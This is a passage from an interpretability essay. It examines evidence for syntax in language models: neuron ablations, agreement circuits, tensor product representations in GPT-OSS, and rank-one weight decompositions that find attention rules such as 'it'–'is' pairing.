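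Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of each BLiMP set to select units, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. This shows that the selected units generally matter more than random ones, but not that they matter only for grammar or that the shared agreement units contribute to every kind of agreement. Under Evans's test, removing a shared part should harm all the abilities that rely on it, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

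Removing neurons can damage much more than a model's grammar. In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified neurons in a small GPT-2 model that consistently distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and set about 5 percent of the model's neurons to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 631 points on grammatical sentences, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. The result shows that the neurons are important, but not that they are specific to grammar, because a model with such high perplexity has lost much of its ability to predict words, and its grammar would suffer whatever the neurons had been doing.

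The narrowest interventions give the best evidence for selectivity. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà reversed the Spanish verbs, the other likely words mostly stayed the same. Adding a direction is also less disruptive than removing a component, since it changes the information the model receives instead of removing it.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that explains agreement may not be the only one. Makou and colleagues tested this with an automated method that removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal affects the output. They applied it to five Pythia models, using words of different frequency, and repeated each search three times. The models' main task was to copy a sequence of words, and a smaller replication used subject-verb agreement.

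The searches found different circuits for common and rare words. In the copying task, only 1 to 2 percent of the connections turned up in all three searches, yet connections found for only one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as with their own. The circuits for agreement also differed but worked across frequency ranges. In every model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. The researchers conclude that one computation can appear as many different circuits. They also checked that their method could detect real differences by testing it on small transformers known to use different components for two rules.

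A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher if they keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components instead of only the chosen connections. A claim that a small circuit explains agreement is therefore hard to assess without knowing what else was left active during the test.

Separately trained models differ even more in their details. Duan and colleagues trained GPT-2 from different random starting points and found that sensitivity to grammar had almost the same profile across layers each time (a correlation of 0.98). But only about 1.5 percent of the most sensitive neurons had the same position in two models. This is weak evidence that the models process grammar differently, because training doesn't tie a neuron's function to its position.

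A definition that named particular neurons or heads would therefore not apply to another model, or even to a later stage of the same model's training. A definition based on what the components do could apply more widely. For example, "detect a plural subject, move that information to the verb position, and favour the matching verb" describes the finished Pythia model well and Gemma 2B roughly, though the two models use different components for these steps.

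The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention such as patching may activate a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Such a pathway could have high sufficiency, since activating it changes the verb, but its necessity should be low, since removing it doesn't affect normal processing. The circuit of 18 neurons and one head scores highly on both measures, so it is unlikely to be a dormant pathway.

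## Representing a sentence as words bound to grammatical roles

The circuit of 18 neurons and one head encodes only whether a sentence's subject is plural. To turn "The spy helped the poet" into the passive, a model must also distinguish the subject from the object. If it confuses them, it will produce "The spy was helped by the poet". A more ambitious definition of syntax therefore requires a model's activations to encode each word together with its grammatical position. Changing one of these word-position pairs should also change the model's output as the grammar predicts.

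Researchers often treat a vector of activations as the sum of vectors for separate concepts, but a sum of word vectors doesn't record which word fills which grammatical role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). The two nouns add up to (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition doesn't matter. The verb contributes the same vector to both sentences, so they get the same code. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of tying each item to its position the binding problem.

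A network could avoid binding words to roles by using one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". But it would then need a separate vector for every word in every role, much as Evans's first speaker needs a separate fact for each of a hundred sentences.

### Binding and unbinding

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution in 1987, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (here, words) and roles (their positions). Each filler and each role has its own vector, which stays the same in every pairing. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. Each pairing produces a grid of numbers, and the sum of these grids is the code for the whole sentence.

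Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (0, 1). The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences and a third role would need longer vectors.

```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object     cats chase dogs
    1  1               0  3               1  4
    2  2       +       0  1       =       2  3

dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object     dogs chase cats
    3  3               0  1               3  4
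    1  1       +       0  2       =       1  3
```

The two sentences now have different codes. To read a filler back, we use an unbinding vector for its role, whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's. Here the unbinding vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (−1, 1) for the object. Taking the dot product of each row of the first code with (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which is "cats". Using (−1, 1) instead gives (−1 + 4, −2 + 3), or (3, 1), which is "dogs". The same two vectors applied to the second code give "dogs" as subject and "cats" as object. The fillers can be recovered exactly if no role vector is a linear combination of the others, and often approximately if one is.

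A network stores activations as lists, not grids, and may use any coordinates. The full formula allows for this:

E = W(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler and *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role. The matrix W resizes, stretches and rotates the sum, and *b* is a fixed vector. A single number in E need not correspond to anything recognisable, but later layers can still use the underlying arrangement of fillers and roles.

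### Replacing a network's activations with the formula

Nobody builds this formula into a language model. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks arrive at it anyway. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles for every input.
2. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and *b* until E is as close as possible to the network's own activations.
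3. Put E in place of those activations, let the rest of the network run, and count how often the output is still correct.

The formula has to reproduce everything the rest of the network uses, whereas a probe succeeds if its target information is anywhere in the activations. The formula is also much less flexible than the alignment maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network. For example, if the researchers define roles as positions counted from the front of a list, replacing Z with U in third place must always add the same vector, whatever else is in the list.

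The method fails with some choices of roles. In ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, roles that record a letter's distance from both ends of the list preserved at least 99.98 percent of the outputs. Counting only from the end did nearly as well, but counting only from the front did badly. Roles that identify a letter by its neighbours also did worse, although there were 729 of them against 21 for distance from both ends, so having more roles does not guarantee a better result.

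### What seven models store at the end of a sentence

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from the Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They examined the activations at the period that ends a sentence, the first position at which a model that processes text from left to right has received all the words and a signal that the sentence is over. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from these activations alone.

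For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect. It stayed perfect when the researchers substituted the formula, with subject, verb and object as the roles. But the subject in these sentences is always the second word, so the "subject" role might just represent the second position in the sentence.

More varied sentences separate the two possibilities. On these, word-order roles, which record a word's distance from both ends of the sentence, fitted much better than roles that record its place in the dependency tree. This might have been because the reconstructing network's task was to produce the words in order, so the researchers trained new networks to produce the sentence's constituent tree or dependency tree instead. Word order still fitted best. They conclude that the activations at periods mainly record the sequence of words, though those at other words may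 be more syntactic.

The separate network sometimes reconstructed sentences better from the formula than from the activations the formula approximates. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71 percent of the varied sentences from the real activations and 96 percent from the formula. McCoy and colleagues argue that the model has an approximate version of a symbolic code and that the formula removes the noise. This fits their general view that neural networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. A less interesting explanation is that the formula starts from the correct words in the correct positions, so it can restore words that the model's activations had lost. The researchers also warn that a good fit does not show that the model contains everything in the formula.

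### GPT-OSS and five sets of roles

Reconstruction by a separate network does not show whether the language model itself uses the code. McCoy and colleagues tested this in GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 whose weights are public. They gave it six tasks. Three were arithmetic, syllogisms, and predicting the output of short Python programs. The other three were putting an English sentence into the passive, turning it into a yes/no question, and changing it from past to present tense.

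The tense task depends on agreement, because English past-tense verbs like "recognized" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. Given "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective", the model must produce "recognizes" to agree with the first "detective", even though "astronauts" is nearer to the verb.

The researchers replaced the activations for the input sentence, at every word and in every layer, and GPT-OSS wrote its answer from the replacements. They compared five sets of roles. For "The spy helped the poet", these imply different contents for the activations at "helped":

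| Set of roles | Contents of the activations at "helped" |
|---|---|
| No positions | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
| Word order, current word only | "helped" as the third word |
| Word order, all words so far | "The", "spy" and "helped", each with its distance from the start and from the current word |
| Grammar, current word only | "helped" as the verb |
| Grammar, all words so far | "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb |

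In the last set, a role also records the grammatical position of the current word, so the subject noun has a different role when encoded at the verb than when encoded at the object. McCoy and colleagues included this because a word probably affects the words it is grammatically connected to differently from the others. For instance, an adjective like "tall" matters more to the noun it describes than to other words.

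The last set fitted best in all six tasks. For the non-linguistic tasks, its positions are things like "second number in the expression". Unmodified, GPT-OSS correctly puts 94 percent of sentences into the passive. When this version of the formula replaced its activations, its average accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on every task, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The last set did better than the sets in which each word encodes only itself, so the activations at a word seem to carry information about earlier words too.

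In the three sentence tasks, the substitutions alone hardly distinguish grammatical structure from word order. Word-order roles for all the words so far did almost as well as grammatical roles, and the grammatical set had more roles, 1,130 against 993 for the passive. Having more roles cannot fully explain the results, since the best set in the syllogism task had fewer roles than its main rival.

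### Moving an adjective

Editing gives better evidence. Since the formula is a sum, researchers can subtract one pair of filler and role and add another. To make GPT-OSS treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists", they compute

new activations = old activations − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

and make the corresponding change at every affected word and layer. Activation patching copies activations from a run on another sentence, whereas these edits come from the formula.

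In the tense task, moving an adjective from object to subject gave the intended output in 98.0 percent of cases. Moving a relative clause, which may also require a verb to switch between singular and plural, worked in 95.8 percent of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase worked in 89.2 percent. The average across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90.3 percent.

The researchers also tried editing only the activations at the target word. This was usually enough to replace the word with another, but it was much less effective for moving the word. Information about structure seems to be spread over more of the sentence than information about which word is present.

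Such edits might still be changing only a word's place in the sequence. To check, the researchers used pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

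In both, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. Grammatically, it moves from the subject's prepositional phrase to the object in one case, and from the object to the object's prepositional phrase in the other. If GPT-OSS encoded only word order, either edit should work on either sentence. The researchers tried both, in both directions and with relative clauses as well:

| Task and construction | Edit designed for this structure | Edit designed for the other structure |
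|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Passive, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

Word order alone cannot explain these results, though the higher figures in the last column suggest that it still has some effect, at least around relative clauses.

However, the results do not show that GPT-OSS represents sentences as trees. The formula has a fixed set of 1,130 roles, each with its own vector, whereas a tree can nest phrases inside phrases without limit. Smolensky's theory allows roles built from other roles, which would be closer to a tree, but McCoy and colleagues used only fixed lists of roles.

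### New combinations of word and role

The formula can fit well even if the network does not combine words with roles systematically. If the formula's vectors are long enough, it can in effect learn a separate vector for every word-role pair, such as "scientist as subject". To rule this out, the researchers refitted the formula without certain pairs and then tested it on sentences that contained them.

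Without systematic binding, the best strategy is to place the familiar words correctly and assign the rest at random. With *n* unfamiliar pairs, this succeeds with probability 1/*n*!, which is 50 percent for two pairs and about 4 percent for four. The researchers tuned the method on sentences with two unfamiliar pairs, where the formula scored 100 percent on all three sentence tasks. In the final tests with several unfamiliar pairs, it clearly beat chance on every task except arithmetic. It failed completely, as it should, on an artificial network in which the researchers had given each pair a random vector.

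This is good evidence for something like Evans's twenty facts, with one state for "scientist" that contributes to every sentence the word appears in. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from GPT-OSS, which has surely processed "scientist" as a subject before. Networks often do badly with familiar words in unfamiliar positions, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for combinations they have seen, so an invented noun like "wugs" would be a harder test.

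The other limit is that these tests show words combining systematically with positions but cannot show that the positions are grammatical. All the sentences in each test followed one fixed pattern, so every grammatical position was also a fixed place in the sequence. The researchers did this to stop a withheld pair from leaking in through a similar position.

### The same formula behind other methods

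If activations really have this form, the formula should also explain why other ways of examining networks work. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive four of them from it:

- Vector analogies. Changing the subject from "cats" to "dogs" adds W((dogs − cats) ⊗ subject), whatever the rest of the sentence is. The difference between two sentences can therefore predict the difference between two others.
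- Linear probes. A probe for the subject undoes W, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with the vector of each word. All these steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix.
- Sparse autoencoders. Each feature detects one pair, such as "actor as subject".
- Activation patching. Swapping activations between two sentences with different subjects replaces one filler in the subject role with another.

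The derivations were tested on sentences like "the actor will see the chef". Probes calculated from the formula, without any training, were about as accurate as trained probes. In three language models, the predicted and measured effects of patching had a correlation above 0.999.

The probe result is the most relevant to syntax because the calculated probes for subject and object use the same word vectors. If a model had unrelated codes for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", there would be no reason to expect these probes to work. But here too the subject always comes in the same place. The formula also leaves a good deal unexplained, since for the language models it was guaranteed to account for only about 60 percent of the variation in the period's activations.

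If Zhang and McCoy are right, all four methods detect the same structure. Success with all four would then be weaker evidence for a claim about syntax than it appears, because the results would not be independent.

### Where the roles come from

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the roles and supplied the rules that assign them to words. McCoy and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they want to know how networks encode structure rather than which structure they encode, and that using known roles keeps the two questions separate. They add that an earlier version of the method learned its own roles. Their defense is reasonable for their purposes, but locating syntax in a network requires determining which structure it encodes.

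The formula can help choose between two theories only when they sort words differently. It needs a separate vector for each role, but the role's name doesn't affect the fit. If two theories divide the words of every test sentence into the same set of positions, they will fit equally well, even if "keys" depends on "are" in one theory and on "table" in the other.

Grammars R and L are easier to tell apart. In "the keys to the cabinet in the office", R puts "keys" at the top level and each later noun one level further down, while L puts "office" at the top and each earlier noun one level further down. Across phrases of different lengths, roles based on these levels would number the nouns from the front for R and from the back for L. The method detected this kind of difference in the networks that reverse lists.

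It is also unclear whether GPT-OSS has one grammar or builds a different structure for each task. All three sentence tasks use ordinary syntactic positions as roles, which fits a single grammar. But the researchers fitted separate vectors for each task, so the model might encode "subject" differently in the passive and present-tense tasks. They could test this by fitting the formula on the passive task and using it to edit sentences in the tense task.

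The instructions may also matter, since these prompts include an explicit request for a grammatical operation. Without such a request, the activations at periods reflected word order more than syntax. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used activations from different positions in the text, but networks may encode only as much structure as a task requires. Small networks trained to alphabetize letters, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, encoded much less about position than the others.

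Choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" also requires finding the subject, even when nobody asks for it. The tense task comes close to testing this but leaves out the crucial sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. To avoid ambiguity about what a relative clause describes, the researchers gave the noun in every prepositional phrase the same number as the noun before it, so their sentences could include "the keys to the cabinets" but not "the keys to the cabinet".

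The formula also describes only activations. When the researchers replace GPT-OSS's activations with the formula's output, their own rules determine that "spy" is the subject, and the model just uses the result. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow, and they do not claim that networks compute tensor products. In a conference abstract, McCoy and coauthors ask whether whole networks, and not only their representations, have compositional structure. When a language model runs normally, no outside program assigns the roles, so the model must use its weights to bind "spy" to the subject position.

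## Looking for syntax in the weights themselves

Activations can show that a model treats "spy" or "keys" as the subject, but not which property of the weights makes it do so. Different weights can produce the same activations on every sentence that researchers happen to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for each noun records whether it is the first noun in the sentence and whether it is the subject. One attention head has weights that respond only to being first, and another has weights that respond only to being the subject:

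| Sentence | Noun | Vector | Score from the "first noun" head | Score from the "subject" head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are… | keys | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| | cabinet | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Among the papers the key to the drawers is… | papers | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| | key | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| | drawers | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the running example, both heads attend to "keys", and patching them would give the same results. They behave differently only on sentences like the one about the papers. A researcher who already knew what the numbers in the vectors stood for could see the difference in the weights without thinking of such a sentence.

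### Heads that follow dependencies

Early attempts to connect grammar with particular parts of a transformer relied on its attention patterns. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found attention heads in BERT that followed particular types of dependency, and Manning and colleagues discussed such heads in 2020. *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* describes a modified version of the 2019 search, applied to 43 types of dependency in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

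These heads are useful but imprecise. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* describes BERT as having learned "coarse approximations" of certain linguistic operations. In *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?*, a parser that inferred sentence structure only from the attention of a Chinese version of BERT scored 52 and 54 percent on two annotated collections, compared with 45 and 46 percent for the best baseline, which used the distances between words together with word vectors. Adding word vectors to the attention raised the scores to 68 percent, so a large part of the parser's success depended on which words were in the sentence.

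The shares of attention are activations, although researchers often call them "attention weights". Finding a head that follows a dependency narrows down where the relevant weights might be, but not by much. In a model with vectors of 768 numbers and heads of size 128, the query and key matrices of one head together contain 196,608 numbers, and the head may use them for several jobs. Earlier layers may also have identified the subject, so that the head only has to detect a label they added.

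### Reading weights one at a time

The most direct approach would be to interpret each weight on its own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this with weights from the MLP layers, the parts of a network that process each word position separately. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to describe those places. They counted a description as correct if restoring the weight only in the places it picked out recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only in all other places recovered at most 25 percent.

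After repeated tests on new text, the descriptions held up for 1.5 percent of the sampled weights in one ordinary model and 0.4 percent in another. In two models trained so that most weights were exactly zero, they held up for 10 and 15 percent of the remaining weights.

It may be easier to look for a grammar in such sparse models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text about equally well. But a grammar found in a specially trained sparse model might not be the one that ordinary models learn. To look for a grammar in ordinary models, researchers need a unit of analysis larger than a single weight and smaller than an attention head.

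### Splitting a matrix into simple parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose such a unit. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent reads one direction *v* of its input and writes one direction *u* of its output. Given an input *x*, it produces (*x* · *v*)*u*, so it does nothing if *x* has no component along *v*. Together, the subcomponents add up to the original matrix:

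W = Σ_c *v*_c ⊗ *u*_c + Δ

Here Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture, and training keeps it small.

The same matrix can be split in many ways. In this invented example, subcomponent A reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), while subcomponent B reads (1, 1) and writes (0, 3):

```
    A           B         whole matrix
  2  1        0  3           2  4
  0  0   +    0  3     =     0  3
```

For the input (1, −1), A gives (2, 1) and B gives (0, 0), because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. One could also split the matrix into its two rows, so that one part reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 4) and the other reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3). The same input would then need both parts, since (2, 4) − (0, 3) = (2, 1).

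Both splits are arithmetically correct. But if the model mostly processes inputs like (1, −1) and (0, 1), A and B give the simpler account, because each of these inputs needs only one of them. The method looks for splits in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. It may use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, since a network can pack more operations into a matrix than the matrix has dimensions.

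### Which parts an input needs

To find which subcomponents matter for a particular input, the researchers train a second network alongside the decomposition. It takes the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance, *g*, at every word position. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the model's predictions unchanged, while a value of 1 means that the whole subcomponent must be kept to preserve them.

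The method tests these estimates by ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m* between its causal importance and 1:

W′ = Σ_c *m*_c (*v*_c ⊗ *u*_c), where *g*_c ≤ *m*_c ≤ 1

The model should make nearly the same predictions with W′ as with W, whatever permitted values the multipliers *m* take. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples them in two ways. Random ablation draws the multipliers at random, and adversarial ablation adjusts them step by step to damage the predictions as much as possible.

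Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once can hide some errors, so it is necessary to test many combinations. For example, one subcomponent might make "are" more probable and another less probable by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the prediction, so both are important.

Without such tests, someone could invent a separate component for every training sentence, designed to give the right output for that sentence alone. This decomposition would reproduce the model's behaviour on the training text but would be only a lookup table. Its outputs go wrong once the multipliers switch on components that belong to other sentences. The tests resemble Chalmers's requirement that an implementation behave correctly for every combination of its parts, and they rule out some of the empty matches that unrestricted alignment maps allow.

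A rank-one subcomponent may still do two unrelated jobs, one when its input points along *v* and another when the input points the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed signs of this and added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, which makes the method more likely to split them up. They regard the penalty as an imperfect measure of simplicity, and one of several possible.

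The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained alive, meaning they had some causal importance, and an average of 205 had some importance at any one word position. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use, counted somewhat differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the method does not simply produce more parts whenever more are available.

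### Splitting the attention score into pairs

The decomposition is particularly useful for attention, because an attention score comes from a query and a key. Substituting the subcomponents for W_Q and W_K in the formula for the score, and ignoring the remainders, gives

score(*i*, *j*) = Σ_c Σ_c′ (*x*ᵢ · *v*_c)(*u*_c · *u*_c′)(*x*ⱼ · *v*_c′) / √*d*

where *c* runs over the query subcomponents and *c*′ over the key subcomponents. Each term is the contribution of one pair. Its outer factors depend on the sentence, since they measure how strongly the two words activate the pair. The middle factor depends on the weights and, in this model, on the distance between the words, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions.

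A researcher can therefore calculate from the weights which pairs of query and key subcomponents would raise attention, in which head and at what distance. The researcher needs text only to find out whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative. This comes much closer to reading a rule in the weights than watching where attention goes does. The number of pairs is also manageable, since the model's second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, or 720 pairs.

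The strongest pair in that layer directs attention to the most recent words. Its query subcomponent is important at 97 percent of positions and its key subcomponent at nearly all of them. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. This is good causal evidence for a rule in the weights, but the rule concerns distance, not syntax trees.

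### Attention to earlier boundaries

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words like "the" and "and". That key subcomponent is important at 16 percent of positions. Together, the two direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, a behaviour Bushnaq and colleagues call "previous syntax boundary" movement.

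The same mechanism appears in nearly all of the layer's six heads, but at different ranges. One head can attend to boundaries many words back, two attend to boundaries a little way back, and another attends weakly to very recent ones. Someone who examined the heads separately could easily miss that they share it.

The behaviour is related to syntax, since punctuation often marks where a constituent begins or ends, but it does not satisfy structure dependence. The pair responds to which symbol occurred and how far back it was. The second comma closes a clause inside the subject in "The keys, which the guard lost, are on the table", but separates items in a list in "The guard lost the keys, the map, and the torch". A rule that referred to the tree would have to treat these commas differently, and nothing in the description of the pair suggests that it does.

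Later layers could still use the boundaries to build something more structured. Some of the value subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions respond to opening brackets, prepositions, and words like "which" that introduce clauses. The researchers suggest that this information helps the model close brackets and keep track of quotations, but they did not establish how later layers use it.

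The web version of the paper (2026) follows one example further. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention-output subcomponents of the second layer at "v" lowers this to 0.015, and the boundary key subcomponent is among the parts that contribute to the prediction. Information from the second layer also partly triggers the third layer's more specific search for an opening bracket. This is closer to what a parser does, but with only one bracket open, the model does not have to keep track of nesting. A better test would be "< ( u", where the model has to close the round bracket before the angled one.

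### "It is" and "there seems"

Two other pairs in the second layer connect verbs to particular earlier words. They share a query subcomponent that responds to many forms of "be", and to verbs like "seem" and "remain" that link a subject to a description. The key subcomponent in one pair responds to "it", and the one in the other pair responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". As a result, "is" and "seems" attend to an earlier "it" or "there".

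The paper describes the pairs as detecting the dummy "it" and the existential "there". A dummy "it" refers to nothing and only fills the subject position, as in "It is likely that the keys are lost". An existential "there" is used to state that something exists, as in "There is a problem". But the "it" pair also responds when "it" refers to something, as in "It is mine". The pair detects the word "it" followed by a suitable verb, and other parts of the network must make any finer distinction.

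The shared query subcomponent also responds to the verb in "she is", but it is usually not causally important there, because neither key subcomponent responds to "she". It is not causally important in sentences like "the challenge is enormous" either. So the pairs do not represent the general relation between a subject and its verb. By Evans's test, a single state that represents that relation should contribute to all of these sentences, including the one about the keys.

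Even for "it", the connection is not reliably grammatical. The researchers call the detector "overzealous" because a verb late in a text can attend strongly to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, even though no syntax tree links the two words. The weights appear to implement a rule about word sequence, something like "if this is a linking verb, attend to an earlier 'it'".

A sentence such as "The guard who found it is tired" would test the pair "it" and "is" at short range. "Guard" is the subject of "is", and "it" is the object of "found", so a structure-dependent mechanism should not treat "it" as the subject of "is".

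Attention from "is" back to "it" also comes too late to affect the choice of verb form. It can help predict what comes next, such as "that" after "It is likely", and the researchers suggest the model learned it for this reason.

Both pairs are easier to locate than the boundary pair. They work mainly in one head and more weakly in a second, with little or no effect in the other four. Naming the subcomponents is still more precise than naming the heads, since a query subcomponent has 1,536 numbers and the layer's whole query matrix has 589,824.

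Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model would have better detectors, and they do not know whether the limitation comes from the early layer or the model's small size. Their results show that the method can identify grammatical regularities in weights, but are weak evidence about how much tree structure larger models use.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The web version also includes an example of pronoun-noun agreement. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found two main paths among the subcomponents behind this prediction. One carries gender information from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Ablating one attention-output subcomponent on the gender path changed the model's top prediction to "his".

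The model probably finds "princess" by its position rather than by identifying it as the subject. The query and key subcomponents on the gender path are important at almost every position, and the researchers interpret them as part of a general tendency to attend to the preceding word, which in this sentence happens to be the subject. In "The princess who met the king lost her crown", the preceding word is not the subject, so that sentence would test whether the model has another way of finding the princess.

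The example also shows how hard it is to locate a behaviour. In a search without adversarial ablation, six subcomponents were enough for the prediction, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary could choose how strongly to switch on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial ablation kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

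The six subcomponents are sufficient for the prediction, but they leave out parts that suppress competing predictions. Their improvement over the full model is a warning sign, as it was when an alignment map outperformed the network it was supposed to describe, because choosing which parts to keep can add information about the right answer. Searches for small circuits without an adversary may often have this problem, and the paper argues that much of the existing literature does.

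### What the decomposition misses

If the subcomponents capture the model's mechanisms, the model should work about as well with only the important ones switched on. In practice it gets noticeably worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
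| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with some causal importance | 2.94 | 12% |

In the last row, the reduced model predicts text about as well as the full model did after 12 percent of its training. The increase in loss means that it assigns the correct next word about a fifth less probability on average. That average does not show how much grammar survived, because the model could have lost mainly facts and rare words. Testing the reduced model on minimal pairs would show whether it still handles agreement.

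Adversarial ablation exposes a more serious weakness. After a 20-step search for the most damaging multipliers, the reduced model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. The divergence rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore change the predictions drastically.

The researchers do not think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can combine many small, accidental effects from parts the model is not using, and even a good decomposition might fail under that kind of attack. They do not know how much robustness is enough. The positive finding about "it" and "is" is still fairly secure, since it rests on particular subcomponents and the words they respond to, but a claim that nothing else in the network contributes to the behaviour would be much less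 so.

The accounts of "her" and ">" are also limited because they show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them. Unlike the model's full procedure, these measurements are not enough to calculate its output for a new sentence.

### Other decompositions in 2026

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that each contain many zeros. Each unit between the two is again a rank-one part, but it reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. The method needed less than 1 percent of the data that the trained alternatives used, and the researchers applied it to one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

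One version constructs the parts from the weights alone, but researchers still need example sentences to determine which parts matter for a task.

Their comparison also raises doubts about Goodfire's method. In the experiments on single matrices, the original method did not preserve the models' behaviour well enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version. This suggests that results may depend on how researchers apply the method, although it does not directly test Goodfire's decomposition of its own four-layer model.

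The four tasks in the study were comparing numbers, identifying the recipient in a sentence with several names, completing documentation for computer code, and choosing gendered pronouns. Choosing pronouns comes closest to grammar, but none of the tasks tests subject-verb agreement. The researchers tested their circuits by setting the other units to their average values or to zero, without an adversary, so these circuits could be incomplete in the same way as the six subcomponents for "her".

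Nobody seems to have applied this kind of decomposition yet to a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The circuit of 18 neurons and one head in Pythia would be a natural place to start. Researchers could split the head's query and key matrices into pairs and see whether any pair distinguishes a subject from the first noun.

### Editing without locating

If changing one part of a model changes its grammar, that part might seem to be where the grammar is. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea about facts. According to the knowledge neuron thesis, a model stores facts such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" in its MLP weights, and researchers can trace each one to a handful of neurons.

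Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. They scored each neuron by estimating how much the probability of the right word changes as the neuron's value rises from zero to its normal level. In BERT, one neuron scored high for both "this" and "that", and another scored high for both "these" and "those". Grammatical number therefore seemed as easy to locate as a fact.

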